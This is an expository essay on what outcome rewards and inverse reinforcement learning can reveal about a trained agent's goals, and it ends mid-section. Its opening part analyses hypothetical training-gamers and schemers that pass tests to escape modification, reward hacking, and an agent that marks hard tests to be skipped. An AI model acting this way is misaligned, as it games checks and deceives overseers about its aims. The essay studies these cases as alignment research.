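# Policies That Earn the Same Reward for Different Reasons: What Outcome Rewards Can and Cannot Reveal About an AI's Goals

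## Rewards, policies and motivations: the terms of the question

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score called the reward, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train expert backgammon programs, and AI companies now use it to train language models to write software and carry out long tasks on a computer.

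The reward depends on what the system does or on the result, not on what the system is trying to achieve. In *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2023) compares this to engineers who make widgets. One tries to make good widgets, and another tries to get good performance reviews. As long as the reviews track the quality of the widgets, both get the same reviews, and a manager who reads only the reviews cannot tell which engineer has which aim. An AI developer who looks only at rewards is in the same position. If the system's aim differs from the intended one, the difference may show up only after training, in a situation where the two aims call for different actions.

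### How training on outcomes works

In reinforcement learning, an agent interacts with an environment. At each step, the agent faces a state, which is its representation of the situation, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and may return a reward. A complete run, such as one game or one programming task, is an episode.

The agent's policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. In a language model, the state is the text so far, the action is the next piece of text, and the model's parameters determine the policy. The return is the total reward in an episode. A policy's expected return is its average return over the training distribution (the situations met in training, weighted by how often they occur). Training adjusts the parameters to raise this average.

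Take a coding agent. It receives an issue, which is a written report of a bug or a missing feature, together with the repository of code that the issue concerns. It reads files, edits code, runs tests and submits a set of changes called a patch. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, describe the standard way to reward such an agent: the reward is 1 if the final patch passes every hidden test and 0 otherwise. If o₁, o₂, …, oₘ are the results of the m tests, each 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, then

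R = o₁ × o₂ × … × oₘ

and a single failure makes the whole product zero. Because R is always 0 or 1, its average is simply the probability of success. An agent that solves 35 issues in every 100 has an expected return of 0.35. Real agents are often closer to that figure than to 1. The 30-billion-parameter model that Xu and colleagues trained solved 26.0% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a common benchmark, on a single attempt before reinforcement learning, and 34.6% after training with the binary reward.

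This is an outcome reward, a score computed only from the result of an episode. Rewards used in practice are slightly more complicated. In *SWE-Master* (2026), the patch has to pass both the tests that failed before the change and the tests that already passed, and the developers multiply the reward by a separate factor when the agent runs out of time or steps instead of submitting. Xu and colleagues give partial credit for intermediate versions of the code. All of these scores depend on test results and how the run ended, not on why the agent wrote the patch.

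The update rule makes the consequence concrete. By default, Xu and colleagues compare each attempt at an issue with the other attempts at the same issue:

credit for an attempt = its reward − the average reward of the other attempts

Suppose the agent makes four attempts and two pass. Each passing attempt gets 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, and each failing one gets 0 − 2/3 = −2/3. In the plain version of the method, every piece of text in an attempt receives that attempt's credit, so if the patch passes, useful steps, wasted steps and any reasoning about the grader all become more likely. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as a basic difficulty of the approach, because one success signal at the end of a long run gives little help in finding the steps that mattered.

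Now suppose all four attempts pass, each for a different reason. Each attempt gets 1 − 1 = 0, so the issue contributes nothing to the update and doesn't reinforce any one reason over the others.

### Four agents that pass the tests

Here, a policy's motivation is whatever its choices are directed at, as shown by how its behaviour would change if its situation or beliefs changed. The word implies nothing about feelings. Mallen and Shlegeris use it in much the same way in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. For them, a motivation makes an AI more likely to choose actions it believes will lead to some result X. Ascribing a motivation to an AI is a way of predicting its choices and doesn't assume that the network contains a distinct "motivation" part. The result can be very modest, and in one of their examples it is that an opening bracket in code should be followed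 by a closing one.

Imagine four competent versions of the coding agent that all score 1 on every training issue. The tests correctly check what each issue asks for, except for one loophole described below.

- The intent-aligned policy aims at what its developers intend, which here is software that does what the issue asks. It passes the tests because working code passes them.
- The reward-seeker aims at reward or the grader's approval for its own sake. (The grader is whatever process assigns the reward: a test suite, a person, or a reward model, which is a second network trained to score outputs.) It writes working code because that is a reliable way to pass.
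- The training-gamer earns reward as a means to another aim. Say it is directed at some result long after training ends. Low scores would lead training to modify it, perhaps changing that aim, so it passes the tests in order to reach deployment unmodified.
- The proxy-pursuer aims at something that went along with reward in training. It may be no more than a habit. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, give the example of a model that always adds a marker telling the test software to skip the difficult tests, without ever reasoning about the reward process.

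The skipping habit earns a 1 only if the agent can edit the tests and the grader does not count a skipped test as a failure. This loophole is a flaw in the grader. Such flaws also put the intent-aligned policy at a disadvantage. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that an agent that aims only to pass correct tests loses reward wherever a test is wrong, whereas an agent that will also satisfy wrong tests does not. The example therefore depends on the assumption that the tests correctly describe the task. Without it, the four agents' scores can differ, and agents with the wrong motivations may score higher.

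### Three kinds of sameness

"These two agents are the same" can mean three things, and arguments about what training can reveal go wrong when they slide between them.

The weakest form of equivalence is reward-equivalence, in which two policies earn the same expected return on the training distribution. Suppose a training set has two equally frequent issues, A and B. If one policy always solves A and never B, and another does the reverse, both have an expected return of 0.5, although their outcomes differ on every episode. Policies with perfect scores can also differ. The intent-aligned policy repairs the faulty function, while the proxy-pursuer disables the test that exposes it, and both earn a 1.

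Two policies are behaviourally equivalent if they choose the same actions with the same probabilities in every training situation. Behaviourally equivalent policies are also reward-equivalent, because the same actions in the same environment produce the same patches and therefore the same pass rate. But reward-equivalent policies can behave differently, as the example of the agent that skips tests shows. The intent-aligned policy and the reward-seeker could be behaviourally equivalent, with both reading the issue, finding the fault and submitting the same repair.

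This condition is stricter than it sounds for a language model, because written reasoning is also a series of actions. A reward-seeker that writes out its thoughts about the grader before fixing the bug behaves differently from an agent that writes only about the bug, even if their patches are identical. An outcome reward does not depend on that difference, but a person reading the transcript might notice it. The reader can't rely on the reasoning being there, though, since Højmark and colleagues note that a model can act on its beliefs about a grader without stating them.

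The strictest condition requires policies to behave the same everywhere, including in situations that training never contained. Suppose a firm installs the coding agent on a project that has no tests, and the agent has good evidence that nobody will check its work. The intent-aligned policy still repairs the fault. The reward-seeker wrote working code in training to earn reward, but working code no longer earns reward here, so its behaviour depends on details that training did not settle, such as whether it expects a grade later. The training-gamer may conclude that it is no longer at risk of being modified and begin to act on its other aim. All three could still have taken the same actions throughout training.

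### When a difference in motive matters

Suppose two policies would choose the same actions with the same probabilities in every situation either could encounter. No behavioural experiment could tell them apart, and users would be equally well off with either. By the behavioural definition above, they have the same motivation.

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, define goals differently. They describe a policy as planning towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects its behaviour by predicting whether the behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. This definition depends partly on how the policy chooses its actions, so in principle two policies could act alike in every situation and still have different goals, though the difference wouldn't matter to anyone deciding whether to deploy a system.

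Developers keep changing a policy's parameters, and two networks that now act identically can respond differently to the next round of training. Carlsmith discusses a related problem for the training-gamer. Once an agent earns reward purely as a means to a further aim, the content of that aim no longer affects its behavior in training, so the aim might drift while the agent's scores stay the same. "Everywhere" therefore has to include what the policy would become, at least when training continues after deployment.

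In practice, the worry is about differences in motivation that eventually lead to different behavior. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to Mallen and Shlegeris's post, discusses reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the grader. One AI does this because it pursues reward in general. Another does it because training gave it a collection of narrow aims, each suited to the tasks it encountered. The two may behave identically in training. A more capable version of the reward-pursuing AI would have an incentive to find new and more drastic ways of securing reward as they became available, including manipulating people. The AI with narrow aims is much less likely to adopt strategies that had no precedent in training. A developer who sees both AIs exploit the same faulty test learns that the test is faulty, but learns very little about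 which AI has which motivation.

### From goal to behaviour, and from behaviour to score

A policy's behaviour depends on its goal, beliefs and abilities, and different goals can produce the same behaviour when they call for the same actions. Ngo and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents earned reward for opening boxes and needed one key for each box. Training had more boxes than keys, so collecting every key always made sense, whether an agent's goal was to open boxes or to gather keys. When the experimenters later supplied more keys than boxes, the agents still competently collected keys they had no use for.

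Scoring the behaviour then loses far more information. A coding agent's run may contain hundreds of choices about which files to read, how to structure the repair and when to stop, and the binary reward reduces them all to a 0 or a 1.

Inferring a goal from a score requires reversing two steps, from goal to behaviour and from behaviour to score. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the study of how to infer a reward function from observed behaviour, deals with the first. Its theorems often assume that the observer knows the behaviour completely, and they show that even then the goal is frequently only partially identifiable, meaning that unlimited data narrow it to a set of candidates but not to a single one. Since the score is computed from the results of behaviour, it cannot contain more information about the goal than the behaviour does. These limits therefore apply to outcome rewards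 too, which also lose information when behaviour is reduced to a score.

### "Reward-seeking" and "training-gaming" in the literature

Authors use these terms for different sets of agents, which can make compatible findings seem contradictory. Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, introduced the phrase "playing the training game" for an AI that knowingly violates its developers' intent when doing so raises its reward. She allows that such an AI may want reward or have other motives. Carlsmith adopted the phrase and distinguished two kinds of training-gamer. A "terminal" training-gamer values doing well by the reward process as an end in itself, like an employee who just likes good reviews. An "instrumental" one does well as a means to something else, like an employee who wants good reviews to get a raise and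 a nicer house. Carlsmith calls an instrumental training-gamer a "schemer" if it seeks power for itself or for other AIs. Instrumental reasons can also have nothing to do with power, as with an AI that earns reward so that its designers will get raises.

Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as conditioning behaviour on what the model believes its grader rewards. They state that this definition does not distinguish an agent that values approval for its own sake from one that uses it to protect another objective. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* uses a narrower definition, in which a "classic reward-seeker" wants high reward on the current episode. Neighbouring types want slightly different things, such as high reinforcement on each individual action.

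| Author | Term | Reward for its own sake | Reward as a means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | playing the training game | included | included |
| Carlsmith | training-gaming | included | included |
| Carlsmith | scheming | excluded | included, if the further aim is power |
| Højmark and colleagues | reward-seeking | included | included |
| Mallen and Shlegeris | reward-seeking | included | excluded |

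From here on, "reward-seeker" means only an agent that aims at reward or approval for its own sake, and "training-gamer" means only an agent that earns reward as a means to something else. Carlsmith's use of "training-gamer" is therefore broader than the one used here, and an agent that scores high on reward-seeking by Højmark and colleagues' method could be either type.

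## What behaviour reveals about a goal: results from inverse reinforcement learning

Suppose a developer knew the exact probability of every action in every state of the training environment, which is far better evidence than a score. Results from inverse reinforcement learning show fairly exactly how much of the agent's goal the developer could work out.

Inverse reinforcement learning represents a goal as a reward function, but "reward" means something different than it does in training. A training reward is a score the grader gives. The reward function here is an observer's hypothesis about the agent, which uses numbers to represent how much each state, action or result counts in its choices. The coding agent that skips difficult tests earns a training reward of 1, but the reward function that best describes its aim might assign a high number to adding skip markers and zero to working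 code.

The standard model is a Markov decision process. It consists of finite sets of states and actions, transition probabilities (the chance that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state), a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γᵗ. Below, "the environment" means everything in this model except the reward function.

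### The rewards that fit an optimal policy

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected return from any state. In the simplest case the reward depends only on the state, so with d states the goal is a list R of d numbers.

Write P_π for the table of transition probabilities when the agent follows its policy, and P_a for the table when it always takes action a. The value V of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent goes next, so V = R + γP_πV. Solving for V gives V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal exactly when no switch to another action would lead to states of higher expected value:

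(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a, in every state.

Suppose an agent in one of two rooms can either stay or move to the other. It always moves from room 1 to room 2 and always stays in room 2. With γ = 0.9, room 2 has value 10R₂ and room 1 has value R₁ + 9R₂, so the inequality reduces to R₂ ≥ R₁. Even an observer who knows the whole policy learns only that the reward in room 2 is at least as high as the reward in room 1. The policy is consistent with rewards (R₁, R₂) of (0, 1), (−50, 3) and (6.99, 7).

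The reward (0, 0) also satisfies the inequality, because setting R = 0 gives 0 ≥ 0 for any environment and policy. An agent with this reward has no preferences, so every policy is optimal for it, including the one the observer saw.

Ng and Russell proposed a rule for choosing among the reward functions that fit an agent's behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes the rule as favouring the reward function that maximises the total margin by which the agent's actions beat the best alternatives, minus a penalty on the size of the rewards. The margin term disfavours the zero reward, and the penalty disfavours complicated rewards. But the rule reflects the observer's preference among explanations, and the behaviour fits the rejected rewards just as well.

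Amin and Singh tested how well this works on a grid of 100 squares, where one square gave the agent a reward of 10, five gave 1 and the rest gave nothing. They generated 100 random mazes on the grid and tried ten penalty strengths. With a single maze, even the best combination of maze and penalty strength misjudged some square's reward by more than 5 on average, over half the range of the rewards.

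### Changes to a goal that never change the optimal policy

Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because some changes to a reward function make no difference to what an optimal agent does anywhere. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is one example. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a much larger family, which they called potential-based shaping. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, with zero for states that end the episode. Now let the reward R depend on the state s, the action a and the next state s′, and replace it with

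R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The proof that this leaves optimal behaviour alone takes a few lines. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Q is the only solution of the Bellman equation, where E averages over next states:

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max_b Q(s′, b)].

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the average:

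Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max_b (Q(s′, b) − Φ(s′))].

The first three terms inside the brackets are R′. So Q − Φ solves the Bellman equation for the new reward, and the new value of each action is its old value minus Φ(s). Φ(s) is the same for every action in s, so their ranking does not change. The proof works for any transition probabilities and needs only that the agent's discount factor is the γ in the formula.

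Suppose the coding agent has a γ of 0.9, and the potential is 1 in the state "has found the fault" and 0 everywhere else. Finding the fault now adds 0.9 to the agent's reward. Leaving that state, whether by fixing the fault or by giving up, subtracts 1, which is discounted to 0.9 if it happens one step later, so the two cancel. Staying in the state subtracts 0.1 per step, so the agent gains nothing by lingering either. An observer therefore cannot distinguish an agent that wants only a working patch from one that also likes finding faults and dislikes moving on by exactly the offsetting amount.

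Engineers use shaping to speed up training, but careless shaping can produce unwanted behaviour. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recalls an experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point. A potential-based bonus would have prevented this, because the agent would have lost the reward it gained for approaching the goal when it rode away again.

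Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the rewards other than shaping and positive scaling can make a previously optimal policy suboptimal. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this to observers with certain kinds of partial knowledge of the transition probabilities. For them, shaping is still the only additive change guaranteed to keep optimal policies optimal. The previous section counted two motivations as different only if the difference would ever show up in behaviour. By that test, two optimal agents whose rewards differ only by shaping have the same motivation, as long as their discount factor stays the same. The worrying ambiguities are between rewards that lead to the same behaviour in the observed environment but different behaviour in another.

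### Comparing sources of evidence

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives a general way to measure how much uncertainty about a reward function each kind of evidence leaves. It treats a source of evidence as a function f that takes a reward function and returns what the observer sees, such as the optimal policy. The invariance partition of f groups reward functions so that R₁ and R₂ are in the same group exactly when f(R₁) = f(R₂). An observer with unlimited data learns only which group the agent's reward function belongs to.

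A source f is no more ambiguous than a source g if any two goals that give the same result under f also give the same result under g. Formally, f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

Their Proposition 2.3 covers evidence derived from other evidence. If g can be computed from f, so that g(R) = h(f(R)) for some function h, then f is no more ambiguous than g. This follows because if f(R₁) = f(R₂), then h(f(R₁)) = h(f(R₂)), which means g(R₁) = g(R₂). The earlier point about test scores and behaviour is one case of this.

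The framework also covers uses of a learned reward. If h is what an engineer wants to compute from that reward, such as the best policy in the same environment, the ambiguity in f does no harm as long as f is no more ambiguous than h.

Apart from shaping, the most important ambiguity in Skalse and colleagues' results is S′-redistribution, which changes the rewards for individual next states but keeps each action's average reward the same. An agent that maximises expected return responds only to that average. For example, a flaky test might pass half the time whatever the agent does. If one agent values a pass at 1 and a failure at 0, and another values them the other way round, running the test is worth 0.5 to both. They act alike if nothing later depends on the result, but they would act differently if an action could change the test's chance of passing.

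Skalse and colleagues work out what each data source leaves undetermined about the reward function, assuming a fixed, fully known environment and unlimited data. They use the term "mask" when the rewards of some set of transitions can take any value.

| What the observer sees | What stays open about the reward |
|---|---|
| Values of all actions under optimal play | S′-redistribution |
| Policy of a Boltzmann-rational agent | S′-redistribution and potential shaping |
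| Optimal policy, with all tied best actions | any change that keeps the same actions best |
| Exact return of every complete episode | shaping with zero potential at starting states, and a mask of unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of complete episodes | shaping with equal potential at all starting states, and a mask of unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of all fragments of episodes | a mask of impossible transitions |

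A Boltzmann-rational agent makes mistakes, and it makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. Its policy is

π(a|s) ∝ exp(βA(s, a)),

where A(s, a) is the advantage of an action, its value minus the value of the best action in that state. The best action has advantage 0 and the others are negative. The number β sets how reliably the agent picks the better option.

These mistakes help the observer estimate how much more the agent values one action than another. If an agent with β = 1 picks one action 80% of the time and the other 20%, the gap in value between them is ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.39. A perfect optimiser would pick the better action every time, whether the gap was 1.39 or 0.001. The estimate depends on the assumed β, though, and with β = 2 the same percentages would mean a gap of 0.69. A language model also chooses its actions with some randomness, but its probabilities need not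 follow this formula.

Watching an agent's episodes can reveal less about its reward than knowing its policy. A Boltzmann-rational agent sometimes tries every action, so unlimited episodes reveal its policy in every state it could reach. An optimal agent may never visit some states it could reach, and Skalse and colleagues show that the rewards there can vary greatly without changing its behaviour, as long as they don't make those states worth visiting.

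In the rows on returns and comparisons, the observer instead sees evaluations of whole episodes under the reward function itself, as when a person scores examples according to their own preferences. A complete list of returns reveals more about the reward function than behaviour does, because one could use it to compute how a Boltzmann-rational agent with a given β would act in every reachable state, but could not compute the returns from that behaviour. Developers have no such list for an AI's own goal. They see the agent's behaviour and the returns of the training reward, which they wrote.

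Comparisons, like mistakes, can reveal how much better one episode is than another. In the noisy model, a labeller who compares two episodes with returns G₁ and G₂ prefers the second with probability exp(βG₂) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)). At β = 1, if the labeller prefers the second episode 73% of the time, its return is higher by about 1. A labeller who never errs reveals only the order of the episodes. Skalse and colleagues point out that the order can be too little information to compute an optimal policy when the environment involves chance, because knowing that A is better than B and B is better than C does not settle whether getting B for certain is better than a coin toss between A and C.

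### How many numbers a policy fixes

Their result for Boltzmann-rational agents lets us quantify the ambiguity. One example is an environment with 10 states, 4 actions in each, no terminal states, a discount factor below 1, and a β known to the observer.

With 10 states and 4 actions, a reward that depends on the state and action has 10 × 4 = 40 numbers. The policy has 4 probabilities in each state, but they add up to 1, so only 3 of them are free. The whole policy therefore has 30 free numbers, which are too few to determine all 40 reward numbers.

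The missing 10 are the values of the states. From the policy, the observer can compute the advantage of every action, because A(s, a) is the logarithm of π(a|s) divided by the highest probability in that state, all divided by β. Now pick any 10 numbers V(s) whatsoever and set

R(s, a) = A(s, a) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

Under this reward, the value of taking action a is R(s, a) + γE[V(s′)], which equals A(s, a) + V(s). The largest advantage in each state is 0, so the best achievable value is V(s) and the advantages are A(s, a), as required. Every choice of V therefore gives a reward that fits the policy. Different choices also give different rewards, because if two gave the same reward, their difference D would satisfy D(s) = γE[D(s′)] in every state, and since γ is below 1, D would have to be 0 everywhere. So the policy fixes 30 of the 40 numbers, and the remaining 10 degrees of freedom are exactly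 those of potential shaping.

If the reward can also depend on the next state, it consists of 10 × 4 × 10 = 400 numbers. For each of the 40 pairs of state and action, behaviour depends only on the average reward over the 10 possible next states, which leaves 9 numbers per pair undetermined, or 360 in all. Shaping leaves another 10 undetermined, so the policy still fixes 30. An observer who does not know β cannot determine the overall scale either, which reduces the 30 to 29.

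| Reward depends on | Numbers in the reward | Fixed by a Boltzmann-rational policy | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| state and action | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| state, action and next state | 400 | 30 | 370 |

In an environment with 10 states and 4 actions in each, a goal can be described by 40 numbers, one for each action in each state. Observing a uniquely optimal policy does not determine the exact value of any of them. In each state the observer learns that one action is better than the other three, which gives 30 inequalities in total, and any of the 40 numbers could change slightly without violating one. There are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 ways to choose one action in each state, so the policy narrows the goal to one of about a million regions in the space of possible goals. This amounts to 20 bits of information about 40 real numbers. If two actions tie for best in a state and the agent uses both, the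 observer learns an equation instead of an inequality.

Knowing only 30 of the 400 numbers is enough for some purposes. In the environment where the observer watched the agent, the other 370 do not affect which actions are best, and Skalse and colleagues find that most of the data sources they study are good enough for computing an optimal policy there. The 360 redistribution numbers start to matter when the transition probabilities change. Skalse and colleagues also have a theorem on how bad the result can be, which belongs in the discussion of new situations.

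The count also depends on which goals the observer considers. If the observer assumes that only the states matter to the agent, the reward has 10 numbers. Unless the four actions lead to much the same places, a Boltzmann-rational policy then determines all of them except for a constant added to every state. The agent is the same as in the case with 400 numbers, but the observer has ruled out most goals in advance, so the conclusion is only as well supported as that assumption.

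### Watching the agent in more than one environment

Amin and Singh divide the ambiguity into two kinds, according to whether more experiments could resolve it. Representational unidentifiability covers changes to the reward that make no difference to optimal behaviour in any environment. In their setting, the reward depends only on the state, and these changes are adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number. For example, rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) for four states differ only in their units. Amin and Singh also put the constant reward in this category, since no series of experiments can rule out an indifferent agent that happened to act this way each time. Experimental unidentifiability covers goals that predict the same behaviour in the environments observed but different behaviour in others.

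They illustrate this with a maze, a grid of squares and walls, in which an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. The agent may value only x, or it may also value another square, y, a little less, and pass through y whenever a shortest path allows it. Its paths in this maze are the same either way. In a maze with different walls, an observer can tell from the agent's route that it values y. In another, where x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, the agent goes to y, and the observer can begin to estimate how much it values y relative to x.

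If the experimenter can set the transition probabilities freely, they show, the number of environments needed is small. The method has two stages:

- Find the best and worst states. Put states in pairs and build an environment in which the agent can stay where it is or switch to its partner. Its choice shows which of the pair it prefers, and every pair can run at once, so each experiment halves the candidates.
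- Place every other state between these two. In each state, offer a choice between staying there for good and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. Adjust α by halving the interval until the agent is nearly indifferent. On a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best, the state's reward is then 1 − α.

With 10 states, finding the best state takes 4 experiments and finding the worst takes another 4. Ten rounds of halving then locate the rewards of all the remaining states to within 0.001, for a total of 18 environments. In general, the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the error allowed. Amin and Singh call it unrealistic to imagine an experimenter with this much control. For the method to work, the agent must also act optimally in each new environment, which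 requires knowing how that environment works, and its goal must stay the same across experiments.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents whose objective includes a bonus for randomness. According to Skalse and colleagues, the policies of such agents leave the same ambiguity about the reward as Boltzmann-rational policies. Suppose two such agents share a reward function on states and actions but face different transition probabilities or discount factors. If their environments differ enough, the two policies together determine the reward up to an added constant.

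The count above shows why. In either environment, the reward equals a part that the policy fixes plus V(s) − γE[V(s′)], where V is unknown. Both environments must give the same reward, which yields 40 equations in 20 unknowns, 10 for each environment. Adding a constant to every reward leaves both policies unchanged, so the equations can determine at most 19 of the 20 unknowns. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that the reward can be recovered up to a constant exactly when the matrix of this system has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. As *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, the method fails when shaping the reward with a non-constant potential in the first environment gives the same result as shaping it with some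 potential in the second. This happens when the two environments are identical, because any potential then has the same effect in both.

This theorem is encouraging, but it assumes that the reward does not depend on the next state. Without that assumption, each environment in the running example still gives at most 30 equations, while there are 400 unknowns, or 390 if the observer does not try to determine the shaping. The observer would therefore need at least 13 environments, which would have to vary the consequences of every action in every state. Goals about results, such as getting a test to pass, may need a reward that depends on the next state.

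Changing the discount factor exposes shaping, but changing the transition probabilities never does, because the proof holds for all of them. In the example of the agent that likes finding faults, the gain of 0.9 cancelled a later penalty of 1 only because the agent discounted that penalty to 0.9. With the same reward function and γ = 0.5, finding a fault and then giving up would be worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the agent would look for faults without intending to fix them.

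### When the agent's planning is unknown too

The results so far assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its goal into actions, whether perfectly or with a known kind of noise. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They had in mind AI systems that would try to learn human preferences from human behaviour, which contains systematic mistakes.

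"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) represents the way an agent turns goals into behaviour as a planner, a function p that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner includes all of the agent's skill, bias and confusion. An observer who sees a policy π has to find a pair (p, R) such that p(R) = π. The paper's first theorem is that some planner makes the pair fit for any policy and any reward function, because a planner can ignore its input and always return π. Without assumptions about the planner, then, observing behaviour cannot rule out any reward function.

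Three of the pairs that always fit are particularly simple:

- a planner that always returns π, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes whichever action has the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward.

More generally, if a planner p and a reward R fit the agent's behaviour, so do the reward −R and the reversed planner, which does with any reward what p would do with its negative. For the coding agent, the observer cannot rule out that it wants to sabotage the code but plans so badly that it repairs the fault every time. The reversed pair predicts the same behaviour as the original in every environment, so Amin and Singh's strategy of watching the agent in other environments does not help.

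Acting on the wrong member of such a pair could have very bad results. A policy's regret is the return of the best policy minus its own return. Armstrong and Mindermann take over a result from work on corrupted rewards: if any reward function between −1 and 1 remains possible, then whatever policy an assistant adopts on the agent's behalf, its regret under some possible reward function is at least half of the worst regret possible. To see why, let R be the reward function for which the worst policy has the greatest regret. A policy's regret under R and its regret under −R add up to the gap between the best and worst returns under R, which is the worst regret possible, so at least one of the two is at least half of that gap.

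Favouring simpler explanations does not reveal the goal here, although it usually gets around results of this kind, known as "no free lunch" theorems. Armstrong and Mindermann show this using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the thing being measured. Applying the planner to the reward produces π, so no pair that fits the policy can be much simpler than π itself. The three pairs above need only π and a few extra instructions, so they are close to this minimum. The reversed pair differs from the original by two minus signs and has almost the same length, so simplicity can't distinguish a goal from its opposite.

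These results hold for programming languages in which basic operations, such as negation or finding a maximum, take little code. Simplicity would favour the true pair in an artificial language that gave it the shortest possible code, but designing such a language would require already knowing the true pair.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but do not prove, that the explanation a sensible person would give is more complicated than the degenerate ones. They argue for this from the messiness of human bias. An accurate account of a person's planning would have to include, for example, why irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about what counts as a rational choice, so the account would include information that the behaviour does not contain. This evidence is about humans, and it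 is less clear that it applies to an artificial agent that plans well and has fewer quirks. Their proof that a preference for simplicity does not rule out the degenerate explanations does apply to such an agent.

A preference for simple rewards is more useful when the observer already has a model of how the agent plans. If the observer assumes a Boltzmann-rational agent with known β, they can use this preference to choose among the rewards that fit, although the policy doesn't show that the simplest one is right. If the observer assumes an optimal agent, the simplest reward that fits is zero, which is why Ng and Russell's rule needed the margin as well as the penalty.

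Observation alone can't establish which goals are plausible or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann suggest adding beliefs about both, which they call normative assumptions. They argue that people must already share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

How much this matters depends on whether the agent will change. Under the previous section's behavioural definition, a competent repairer has the same motivation as a saboteur so incompetent that it acts like the repairer in every situation. But further training that improved the agent's planning without changing its goal would make the repairer better at repairs and the saboteur better at sabotage. Evidence of general competence, such as success at many unrelated tasks, makes the saboteur implausible, but only if we assume that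 skill at one task goes with skill at others. This is a reasonable assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann call normative.

### Wrong models of the agent

In practice, an observer usually knows something about how an agent plans but is rarely exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this case, known as misspecification, in which the observer uses a definite but somewhat wrong model of how the agent chooses. For the standard models, they derive necessary and sufficient conditions on how far the agent's actual policy can depart from the model before the inferred reward goes wrong. These conditions can be checked, at least for an agent whose true policy and planning are known. In earlier experiments that they review, wrong models could cause large errors in the inferred reward, and the errors shrank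 as the models improved.

*Offline Inverse RL* (2024) gives efficient algorithms that return a feasible set, the rewards compatible with a fixed collection of recorded behaviour, instead of selecting one reward by a rule like Ng and Russell's. This output seems better for safety questions, because a developer would want to know whether the set still contained any dangerous goal.

Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, study agents that don't use exponential discounting, which gives a reward t steps away a weight of γᵗ. Behavioural research suggests that people are closer to hyperbolic discounting, where the weight is 1/(1 + kt) for some constant k. In the paper's example, k is 1 and an agent can buy a gym membership (reward −1), then exercise (−16), then enjoy the benefits (30). At the start, the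 plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the agent buys the membership. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the agent goes home. Only exponential discounting avoids such reversals.

When an agent's preferences shift over time, "the optimal policy" no longer has a single meaning, so Skalse and Abate define several models of how such an agent might behave. They prove that inverse reinforcement learning generally can't recover enough of these agents' reward to identify the correct optimal policy, even in the environment where the observer watched the agent. With the exponential models, the remaining ambiguity didn't affect which actions were best in that environment. Their result covers any non-exponential way of weighing the future, including counting the next n steps in full and ignoring everything after them.

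## How many policies earn the same reward

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a policy the observer knows. A developer who has only an average score does not know the policy, and a great many policies can have the same average. How many there are depends mostly on whether that average is the highest possible. A change of variables makes the number easy to calculate.

### Return as a weighted sum

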